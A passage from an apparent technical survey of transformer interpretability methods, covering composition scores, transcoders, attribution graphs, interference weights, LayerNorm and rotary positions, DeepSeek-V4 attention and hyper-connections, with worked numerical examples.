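The scores can also be pooled to find directions in the stream that many heads use. Wang calculated how strongly a direction $v$ connects to each head's query, key, value and output matrices, and to the embeddings and unembedding, then added up the squared scores. With every matrix $X$ oriented so that its columns lie in the stream, the total is

$$v^T S\, v, \qquad S = \sum_X \frac{X X^T}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

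The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the most widely used directions. Induction depends on the order of tokens, so Wang chose the two of the top ten that overlap most with position information relative to token information. GPT-2's position embeddings are part of its weights. The Pythia models have no position embeddings, so the method cannot rely on their weights alone. Wang had to run them on random tokens to estimate how position affects the stream.

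Removing the two directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding destroyed most of the induction gain in six models, while removing two random directions destroyed at most 3%. But it also damaged the models' predictions on ordinary text:

| Model | Induction gain lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 nats |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 nats |
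| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 nats |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 nats |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 nats |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 nats |

A rise of 1.6 nats divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 5, and a rise of 8.6 nats divides it by more than 5,000. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models lost most of their ability to predict text. The two directions are necessary for induction in these models, but only the results for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large suggest anything specific to induction. Even in those two models, the loss rose by 1.3 to 1.6 nats, which indicates a lot of damage beyond induction.

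### Are singular values signal or distortion?

Wang treats a singular value as the gain of a channel, so if a head writes very weakly along a direction, sharing that direction with another head should count for little. Wang also defends using $W_{QK}$ instead of $W_K$ alone for keys, because a head may have a key direction that none of its queries match. Such a direction has no effect on attention and gets a singular value near zero in $W_{QK}$, but the projection kernel counts it in full. Cho and colleagues similarly describe heads as channels that pass information only if the singular values involved are large enough.

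Yamagiwa and colleagues reply, in effect, that a few strong directions can hide how much two heads share. They also object that the score changes if we insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads, even though this leaves the product $RW$ unchanged. The second objection also applies to their own measure, the projection kernel. For two heads with one direction each, the kernel equals the squared composition score, so it changes in the same way.

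Even a weak direction can matter if the stream contains enough of it, as often happens in attention scores. That amount depends on the text, so neither measure can show whether a model uses a connection.

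## How do MLP layers and learned features fit into the sum?

An MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream just as an attention head does, so it has a term in every sum so far. We can split a neuron's input and output into parts, but we can't multiply out a path through the neuron because it applies a nonlinear function to its input. Researchers deal with this by freezing the nonlinearity on one prompt, training a sparser network to imitate the layer, or building models without the nonlinearity.

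### Linear on both sides

Let $r_n$ be the reading weights of neuron $n$ (its row of $W_{\text{in}}$), $b_n$ its bias, $w_n$ its fixed output vector and $\phi$ the nonlinear function. The neuron's activation is

$$g_n = \phi\Big(b_n + \sum_c r_n\cdot c\Big)$$

where $c$ runs over everything written to the stream so far, and the neuron writes $g_n w_n$. Every step except $\phi$ is linear.

In a one-layer model, everything a neuron reads comes from the tokens, either directly or through a head. If $e_j$ is the embedding at position $j$, the input at position $i$ is

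$$b_n + r_n^T e_i + \sum_h\sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\; r_n^T W^h_{OV}\, e_j$$

The virtual weights form one table for the direct path, $W_{\text{in}}W_E$, and one for each head, $W_{\text{in}}W^h_{OV}W_E$. Each of these tables has a row for every neuron and a column for every token. Another table, $W_U W_{\text{out}}$, gives each neuron's effect on the logits.

For example, a neuron might use the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The current token adds 2 to the neuron's input. A head gives a weight of 0.8 to an earlier token whose table entry is 5, which adds 4. With a bias of −3, the input is 3, so the activation is also 3. Without the head, the input would be −1 and the activation 0, a loss of 3. Without the current token, the input and activation would both be 1, a loss of 2. The two losses add up to 5, which is more than the activation, so there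 is no obvious way to divide the activation between the token and the head.

Path expansion stops at the MLP's activation function $\phi$ because it multiplies out a product of linear steps, and $\phi(a+b)$ does not generally equal $\phi(a)+\phi(b)$. A path can end at a neuron's input, and a new one can start at its output, but no fixed linear map connects the two.

An analysis that covers only attention layers leaves out most of the weights in a transformer's layers. With a stream of width $d$, an attention layer has about $4d^2$ weights in its query, key, value and output matrices. An MLP layer with the usual $4d$ neurons has about $8d^2$, or two thirds of the two layers' combined weights. In GPT-2 small, that is 4.7 million weights per MLP layer and 2.4 million per attention layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that we can understand even less than the remaining third without the MLP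 layers, because many attention heads exchange information with them.

Freezing lets us split the neuron's activation into contributions on a single prompt. We can write the activation as the neuron's input times a gate, which is 1 here because the input is positive. If we hold the gate at 1, the activation splits into 2 + 4 − 3 = 3. Many newer models use SiLU, $x\cdot\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and researchers can freeze $\sigma(x)$ in the same way. As with a frozen attention pattern, the split holds only for that prompt. If we removed the head, which contributes the 4, the frozen neuron would give −1, while the real one would give 0.

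### From neurons to transcoders

Correctly splitting a neuron's input into contributions is of little use if we don't know what the neuron's activity means. Many neurons are *polysemantic*: they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A virtual weight between two such neurons mixes the connections between all their concepts.

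Sparse autoencoders can find more interpretable features in an MLP layer's output, but each of these features typically combines a very large number of neurons. To find out what made a feature active, a researcher would have to work back through all their nonlinearities. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by training a network to imitate the whole layer. This *transcoder* computes

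$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

It has the same form as an MLP layer but many more units, called features. Training minimises the squared difference from the real layer's output plus a penalty on the activations, so that only a few features are active on any token. Each feature has an encoder vector, with which it reads, and a decoder vector, which it writes. Feature $s$ contributes

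$$z_s\,\big(\text{dec}_s\cdot\text{enc}_t\big)$$

to the input of a feature $t$ in a later layer at the same position. The product in brackets is a virtual weight that stays the same for every text. If a head carries the information from position $j$ to position $i$, the contribution is $A_{ij}\,z_s\,(\text{enc}_t^T\, W_{OV}\,\text{dec}_s)$. The nonlinearity is still there, but each step now crosses one ReLU instead of thousands.

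Multiplying the token embeddings by a feature's encoder vector, $W_E^T\,\text{enc}_t$, gives how much each vocabulary entry directly adds to the feature's input. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

To test whether such weights are informative, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to infer what features respond to without looking at any text. They traced one feature in GPT-2 small's ninth layer back to earlier features whose top tokens were semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". In a blind comparison, they also judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse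 autoencoder.

A harder test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the $k$ most variable transcoder features or neurons in one MLP layer. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

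### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extended this to whole models. In its *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads the stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLP layers with these features gives a *replacement model*. The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the figure comes from relatively hard cases.

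| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Matching half the time is not enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, and add the difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output at every layer and position. This model reproduces the original activations and logits exactly. An *attribution graph* shows how the model's parts affect each other. The graph's nodes are tokens, active features, logits and *error nodes*, which represent the added differences. Its edges are linear. An edge from $s$ to $t$ is the activation of $s$ times a weight that sums over all routes through the stream and the frozen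 heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input.

The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for saying each word's first letter to features for saying "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

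The match is exact partly because the error nodes absorb whatever the features miss, and these nodes have no inputs to trace. When a user hid a request for malware in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar dependence on error nodes in earlier circuits made of autoencoder features, where removing them from the stream severely disrupted the model. Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't show why heads attend where they do, which the QK attributions described earlier were designed to explain.

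Transcoders can also match the model's activations without using the same mechanism. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in layer 1, which is easier to read but hides Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graphs by removing features, and found that one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. When they perturbed the residual stream directly, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the local replacement model's predictions, but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

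*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the simpler per-layer version. To check a feature's label, it changes the activations from $z$ to $z'$ and adds $W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$ to the real MLP layer's output.

### Weights that do no useful work

An attribution graph describes one prompt. The virtual weights between features are the same on every prompt, so in principle they could describe the whole model. For a cross-layer transcoder, the weight from $s$ to $t$ is

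$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell}\text{dec}_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot\text{enc}_t$$

where the sum runs over the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads. The trouble is that millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has a nonzero weight, including pairs that are never active together. Researchers call the ones that do nothing useful *interference weights*.

Three features in a plane are enough to produce them. Suppose each feature should pass its value to itself and to no other, so the ideal weights are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The best the plane allows is to put the directions 120° apart, which gives

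$$\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{bmatrix}$$

More generally, if $n$ features read and write unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the matrix of their dot products has a rank of at most $d$ and a diagonal that sums to $n$. Its squared entries must then add up to at least $n^2/d$. The diagonal accounts for only $n$ of this, so the typical size (root mean square) of the other entries is at least

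$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is 0.20. No training method can remove it, although training can choose which pairs interfere.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied networks of this kind. They compare two definitions of interference: the difference between a weight and the value it would have if there were room for every feature, or a weight that does not reduce the loss. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the useful weights agreed and the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. They ask readers to have low confidence in the claims of this informal note, but they explain that Anthropic turned to graphs of single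 prompts largely to avoid the problem of interference.

### Correcting for features that are active together

One remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku 10,000 two-number additions and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" connected to features for saying a number that ends in 5.

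Another remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. If $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts, the *target-weighted expected residual attribution* is

$$V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

Suppose a target has activations of 1, 3, 0 and 0 on four tokens. Source A has a virtual weight of 5 to it and activations of 0, 0, 4 and 4. Source B has a virtual weight of 1 and activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0. A is never active on the same token as the target, so its corrected weight is 0. B's corrected weight is 1 · (8/4) / (4/4) = 2. In the 18-layer model, this correction removed many unrelated connections from a feature for saying the name of a game.

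The correction can also make a tiny virtual weight look important just because two features often occur together, and it misses inhibition. If A had a weight of −5 and reliably kept the target inactive, the two would never be active together and the corrected weight would still be 0. This matters because in Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, which helps determine whether the model answers.

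Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested a similar correction on image models, multiplying each virtual weight by how often both features are active. For 50 types of object, they replaced the ten features with the highest scores by their averages and measured the model's accuracy:

| Features removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
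| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Highest raw virtual weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Most often active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Highest corrected weights | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The corrected weights find more important features than either ingredient alone, although the advantage is small in DINO. The experiment removes features rather than connections, so it supports the ranking but doesn't confirm that information flows along the connections.

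### Reading every weight of a small model

Turner and colleagues used a more direct measure on the one-layer model they rewrote as 331 million virtual weights. They call a weight *helpful* if removing it raises the loss. Measuring this takes a lot of computation, so they also estimate how much each weight changes the output probabilities, which they call its *effectiveness*. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

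One feature, active on line breaks in blocks of program declarations, shows how the direct and attention tables work together. Its largest positive direct weights come from token positions, but the position input arriving through attention almost exactly cancels them. A ranking by size would have hidden the most effective weights, which are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies a similar amount of input on line breaks and other whitespace in code, and the negative direct weights keep the feature inactive on everything but line breaks.

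Even so, the model remained complex. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times as many as the original model has. They suspect the problem is the choice of features and that a better set would need fewer connections.

### Are neurons so bad after all?

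Two studies from 2026 question whether learned features are always better than neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons wrongly treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. Those coordinates have no privileged basis, but the activations before $W_{\text{out}}$ do, and using these activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

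Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their effect on subject-verb agreement, such as "are" after "The parents". They estimated these effects with the nonlinearities frozen, then tested the ranking on the unmodified model. Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the activations of the rest with averages preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. This set of neurons is as compact as the circuits made from autoencoder features, though the test sentences follow simple templates.

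In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders and counted a feature as a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder vectors both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. The share was 13% to 25% in a set of transcoders they trained by a different method.

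The other features look less reliable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a million-feature transcoder from another random start, only about 22,000 features reappeared, and nearly half of those were neuron features. They also compared how the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder and the neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. A virtual weight between two features that match no neuron may therefore describe the transcoder better than the model.

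Neurons are still polysemantic. Their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker activations are harder to interpret. Transcoders are also much better at isolating specific phrases. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron's strongest example almost never did.

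### Models without the nonlinearity

A *bilinear* MLP layer replaces $\phi$ with a product. Each neuron reads the stream with two sets of weights, $r_n$ and $q_n$, and multiplies the results:

$$g_n = (r_n\cdot x)(q_n\cdot x) = \sum_a\sum_b (r_n\cdot c_a)(q_n\cdot c_b)$$

The activation is now a sum over pairs of earlier components, like an attention score, and nothing has to be frozen to split it this way. Suppose a token writes (2, 0), a head writes (1, 3), and the neuron reads with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its activation is the product of the two readings, 3 · 3 = 9. Of this, 6 comes from the token's first coordinate paired with the head's second, 3 comes from the head paired with itself, and the other two pairs give 0.

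The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that a three-dimensional table of weights describes a bilinear MLP layer exactly, so researchers can analyse the layer without running it on any text. The entry for output coordinate $k$ and input coordinates $a$ and $b$ is $\sum_n w_{n,k}\,r_{n,a}\,q_{n,b}$. Depth remains a problem because each layer can double the degree of the polynomial that the network computes, so after 12 layers a term can multiply together as many as $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ embedding values. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids writing out the full table by keeping a small one for each layer and calculating the required quantities from those. It also cites several studies in which transformers with bilinear MLP and attention layers perform about as well as standard ones.

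Few existing language models have this form, but some come close. In the gated MLP layers of Gemma and Llama, a neuron multiplies one reading by a nonlinear function of another. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that this product is approximately bilinear when the neuron is strongly active.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead trains models with most of their weights forced to zero. In one model trained on Python code, a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges was enough to close strings almost perfectly. However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which such circuits were small and readable but could still misrepresent how the model worked.

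## What do normalisation, rotary positions and newer designs do to the decomposition?

Most of the formulas so far describe GPT-2 with its normalisation scales frozen. If the scales are not frozen, normalisation makes each term's effect on the logits depend on all the other terms. Newer models also differ from GPT-2 in how they handle positions, keys and values, and some replace the single residual stream. The final state is still a sum in all of these designs, but researchers have to freeze more quantities to write it down.

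### Taking LayerNorm apart

LayerNorm applies four operations to a stream $x$ of width $d$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the coordinates, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, $\gamma$ the learned gains and $\beta$ the learned bias. ($\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.) Three of these operations can move into the matrix $W$ that reads the result. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by $I-\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T/d$, the gains form a diagonal matrix, and the bias adds a constant:

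$$W\,\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\widetilde W x + W\beta, \qquad \widetilde W = W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I-\frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T}{d}\Big)$$

Suppose the stream is (5, 1, 0) and a component reads the first coordinate with a gain of 2. The mean is 2, so before the division the component gets 2 · (5 − 2) = 6. The folded reading weights are (4/3, −2/3, −2/3), and their dot product with the stream is also 6. These weights add up to zero, so a component that writes the same number to every coordinate doesn't change what any other component reads.

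The division by $\sigma$ can't move into the weights because $\sigma$ depends on the stream. GPT-2 small normalises twice in each layer and once before the unembedding, so it calculates 25 scales at every position. Direct logit attribution has to freeze only the last one, but tracing a longer path requires freezing the scale for every component that reads from the stream along the way.

### What happens when the scale changes

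In the four-component example of direct logit attribution, the final stream was (4, 2), its root mean square was 3.162, and the logit difference was 1.897. Head A wrote (2, 1) and contributed 0.949. If we delete this vector and keep the old scale, the logit difference falls to 3 / 3.162 = 0.949. But the real model would recalculate the scale. The remaining stream is (2, 1), with a root mean square of 1.581, so the logit difference stays at 3 / 1.581 = 1.897.

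This happens because head A's vector is exactly half of the final stream. Removing it makes the stream shorter but leaves its direction the same, and normalisation discards the length. In this example, the logit difference is always twice the cosine of the angle between the stream and the direction (1, 1). The other components give different results:

| Component removed | Frozen contribution | Fall in the logit difference with a new scale |
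|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.316 | −0.064 |
| Head A | 0.949 | 0 |
| Head B | −0.316 | −0.083 |
| MLP | 0.949 | 0.483 |

Head A and the MLP contribute equally to the logit difference, but of the two, only removing the MLP changes it much. The embedding's contribution is positive, yet removing it raises the logit difference because the embedding turns the stream away from the direction (1, 1).

For a small vector $c$, calculus gives the correction. If $L = u\cdot x/\rho$ is the logit difference, where $\rho$ is the root mean square, then removing $c$ lowers it by approximately

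$$\frac{u\cdot c}{\rho} - L\,\frac{x\cdot c}{\|x\|^2}$$

The first part is the frozen contribution, and the second is $L$ multiplied by the share of the stream's length that $c$ supplies. The shares of all components add up to one, so the corrected effects must add up to zero. This is consistent with the fact that multiplying every component's output by the same factor would change nothing. The rescaling is also one reason why models partly compensate for deleted components.

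A component can affect the prediction even when its contribution is zero. Suppose the stream (4, 2) includes a component's output of (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1). Removing it leaves (3, 3) and raises the logit difference from 1.897 to 2. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer appear to work this way. These *confidence neurons* have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so they mainly change the scale, which changes the size of all the differences between logits.

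### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested whether GPT-2 needs the changing scale. They replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model irreparably, so they replaced one normalisation at a time and trained the model further after each step. They replaced the normalisations before the MLP layers first, then those before attention, and the final normalisation last. An extra training penalty kept the standard deviation similar across positions.

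The table gives the loss in nats on a large collection of texts called the Pile, after they removed sequences with tokens that never occur in the data used for the extra training:

| Model | Original | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

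The increases are small, but further training did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the mean loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a few sequences with extremely overconfident predictions account for the difference in means. LayerNorm may therefore matter little for ordinary text but still protect the model on unusual input. The models without it were also generally more confident. Removing any of the three main confidence neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, as expected if these neurons act by changing LayerNorm's scale.

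Baroni and colleagues then measured how much frozen contributions differ from real direct effects. For every head in GPT-2 small, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recalculated the scale, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. On average, the frozen contributions differed from this change by 49% of its typical size. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was 0%, as the algebra requires.

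The 49% may overstate the error for logit differences. If two logits are −100 and −102, a 1% change in the scale moves each by about 1 but changes their difference by only 0.02. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so their figure includes shifts shared by all tokens, which don't affect the softmax output.

Removing LayerNorm did not make *attribution patching* more accurate on 480 sentences of the Mary-and-John type. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another, which is faster than rerunning the model for every copy. Some researchers had blamed LayerNorm for errors in these estimates. The errors that remain without it presumably come from attention and the MLP layers, whose nonlinearities play no part in direct attribution.

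The models without LayerNorm are useful for checking such claims, but they aren't exact copies of the originals. In GPT-2 medium, the length of the first token's residual stream vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, while in the version without LayerNorm it stays between 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues warn that a result about one model may not hold for the other.

### Rotary positions

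GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream. Many later models leave the stream alone and instead use *rotary positions*, which turn the queries and keys. They divide the coordinates of a query or key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. Let $R_i$ be the matrix that does this at position $i$. Turning back by $i$ steps and forward by $j$ steps is the same as turning by $j-i$ steps, so

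$$s_{ij} = (R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$$

In place of a single $W_{QK}$, the head has a family of matrices, one for each distance between the two tokens.

Suppose a head has width 2 and its queries and keys turn by 30° per position. If the unrotated query and key are both (1, 0), the score is 1 when the two positions are the same, 0.866 when the key is one position back, 0.5 at two back and 0 at three back. If the key instead starts 30° ahead of the query, the scores at the same distances are 0.866, 1, 0.866 and 0.5. The head then attends most to the previous token, using only a direction in the stream that every token shares. The Pythia models use rotary positions, which is why Wang found no position embeddings in their weights.

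On a given prompt, the distance between two tokens is known, so an attention score still splits exactly into pairs of components, with nothing new to freeze. Analysis from the weights alone becomes harder, because each distance has its own expanded QK table, and the singular vectors and the Q- and K-composition scores can also change with distance. The plain product $W_Q^T W_K$ describes only distance zero, where a token attends to its own position.

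Rotary positions also limit which changes we can make to the queries and keys without changing the attention scores. Without them, we can apply any invertible matrix $M$ to the queries if we cancel it with its inverse in the keys. With them, $M$ must also give the same result whether we apply it before or after the rotation. If every pair of coordinates turns at a different speed, $M$ can only rotate and rescale within each pair. We can therefore ask what a pair does, even though a single coordinate of a key still has no fixed meaning.

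Some models have no position encoding. Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot AI, is one of them. SGLang, a project that builds software for running language models, explains that the model tracks token order through 69 of its 93 layers. These layers process tokens in sequence and update a running memory at each step. The other 24 layers use ordinary attention scores, so each of their heads has a single $W_{QK}$ again.

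### Attention in a current open model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open model, with versions of 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, that combines several changes to attention. The model rotates only the last 64 coordinates of each query and key, so $W_{QK}$ is the sum of a fixed matrix and one that depends on the distance between tokens.

It also uses one vector as both key and value, and all the heads in a layer share it. Let $W_C$ be the matrix that calculates this vector from the stream at the source. A rotated key is then also a rotated value, so the head's output would depend on the absolute position of each source. DeepSeek removes this dependence by rotating the output back by the destination's position. Leaving normalisation aside, the two circuits become

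$$W_{QK}^{(j-i)} = W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_C, \qquad W_{OV}^{(j-i)} = W_O R_{j-i} W_C$$

The information a head copies can now depend on distance, and K- and V-composition use the same reading matrix. An induction head is still possible, but the shared vector must contain both the token at its own position and the one before it, so that the query can match the earlier token while $W_O$ copies the later one.

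The model normalises the queries and the shared vectors just before calculating the scores, which prevents very large scores from disrupting training. This adds two scales to freeze:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_{QK}^{(j-i)}\, x_j}{\rho^Q_i\,\rho^C_j}$$

The query's scale $\rho^Q_i$ is the same for every source, so it only makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter. The source's scale $\rho^C_j$ can change which source gets the highest score. It also divides the value, because the key and value are the same vector.

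To handle texts of up to a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4 merges the shared vectors of neighbouring tokens into one, using weights that it calculates from the text. Recent tokens also remain available separately. In some layers, a further step selects which merged vectors a query can attend to. We can still split a head's output by token if we freeze the merging weights and the selection, but a high attention weight on a merged vector applies to a group of tokens.

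The last change affects the attention weights. Each head has a learned number $z$, a *sink logit*, that takes part in the softmax without corresponding to any token:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{z} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights can now add up to less than one, so a head can write almost nothing without having to attend to an unimportant token. Adding the same constant to every score now changes the weights too. The small head from earlier had scores of 0, 2 and 0 and attention weights of 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. With a sink logit of 3, the weights fall to 0.034, 0.251 and 0.034. If a component then adds 6 to all three scores, they rise to 0.106, 0.783 and 0.106. The centring that removes such constants from ordinary heads would hide the cause of this rise.

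### Normalising after a layer

GPT-2 and most current models normalise the stream only as a layer reads it. Some designs instead normalise the layer's output before adding it:

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{norm}\big(F_\ell(x_{\ell-1})\big)$$

The stream is still a sum of layer outputs. But to split an attention layer's output into contributions from each head, we have to hold the output's scale fixed, because it depends on the combined output of all the layer's heads.

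The original transformer of 2017 normalised the stream itself after each addition:

$$x_\ell = \text{norm}\big(x_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(x_{\ell-1})\big)$$

Every later normalisation then rescales everything written so far. If three later layers each divide the stream by 2, a vector written before them shrinks to an eighth of its size. The final stream is still linear in the layer outputs if we hold the scales fixed, but each output has a coefficient, and the learned gains can also change the output's direction.

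### Several streams in place of one

Coefficients of this kind are central to *hyper-connections*, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model keeps $n$ streams at each position, usually four. As *go-mHC* (2026) explains, they all start as copies of the embedding, and with a single stream and all weights equal to one, the design is an ordinary transformer. Let $x^s_\ell$ be stream $s$ after layer $\ell$, where attention and MLP layers count separately. Each layer reads a weighted sum of the streams. The model then mixes the streams with each other and adds the layer's output $f_\ell$ to each of them with a different weight:

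$$f_\ell = F_\ell\Big(\sum_t r_{\ell,t}\,x^t_{\ell-1}\Big), \qquad x^s_\ell = \sum_t M_{\ell,st}\,x^t_{\ell-1} + w_{\ell,s}\,f_\ell$$

The reading weights $r$, the writing weights $w$ and the mixing matrix $M$ are partly fixed and partly calculated from the streams at that position. If we freeze them, we can unroll the rule as before:

$$x^s_{\text{final}} = g_{s,0}\,x_0 + \sum_\ell g_{s,\ell}\,f_\ell$$

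where $g_{s,\ell}$ is entry $s$ of the vector $M_{\text{last}}\cdots M_{\ell+1}\,w_\ell$. Each final stream is still a linear sum. The mixing combines whole streams and never coordinates within a stream, so every output keeps its original direction and only its size changes.

Take two streams that start as $x_0$. Layer 1 writes only to the first, so the streams become $x_0+f_1$ and $x_0$. If layer 2 reads them with weights 0.2 and 0.8, it receives $x_0+0.2f_1$. The virtual weights from layer 1 to layer 2 are the usual product of matrices multiplied by 0.2. That factor can differ from one token to the next, so the weights alone show which directions connect two layers but not how strongly. Now suppose the model keeps 75% of each stream, takes 25% from the other, and adds half of $f_2$ to both:

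$$x^1 = x_0 + 0.75f_1 + 0.5f_2, \qquad x^2 = x_0 + 0.25f_1 + 0.5f_2$$

If the model then combines the streams into one vector with another weighted sum, each component has a single coefficient in the logits, and direct attribution works as before.

The original version places no limits on the mixing matrices. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) reports that products of these matrices could amplify signals up to about 3,000-fold in a 27-billion-parameter model, and that training became unstable. The frozen sum would still be exact in such a model, but its terms could be very large and nearly cancel each other out.

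Their *manifold-constrained hyper-connections* require every mixing matrix to have no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns to add up to one. To do this, the model makes the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The largest amplification fell to about 1.6. It is not exactly 1 because 20 rounds only approximate the constraint.

The constraint also makes the decomposition simpler. Because each column adds up to one, mixing moves a component's output between streams without changing its total, as with 0.75 and 0.25 in the example. If a model ended by adding up the streams with equal weights, a component's coefficient would be the sum of its writing weights. Mixing would then not affect direct attribution, though it would still affect what the layers in between read.

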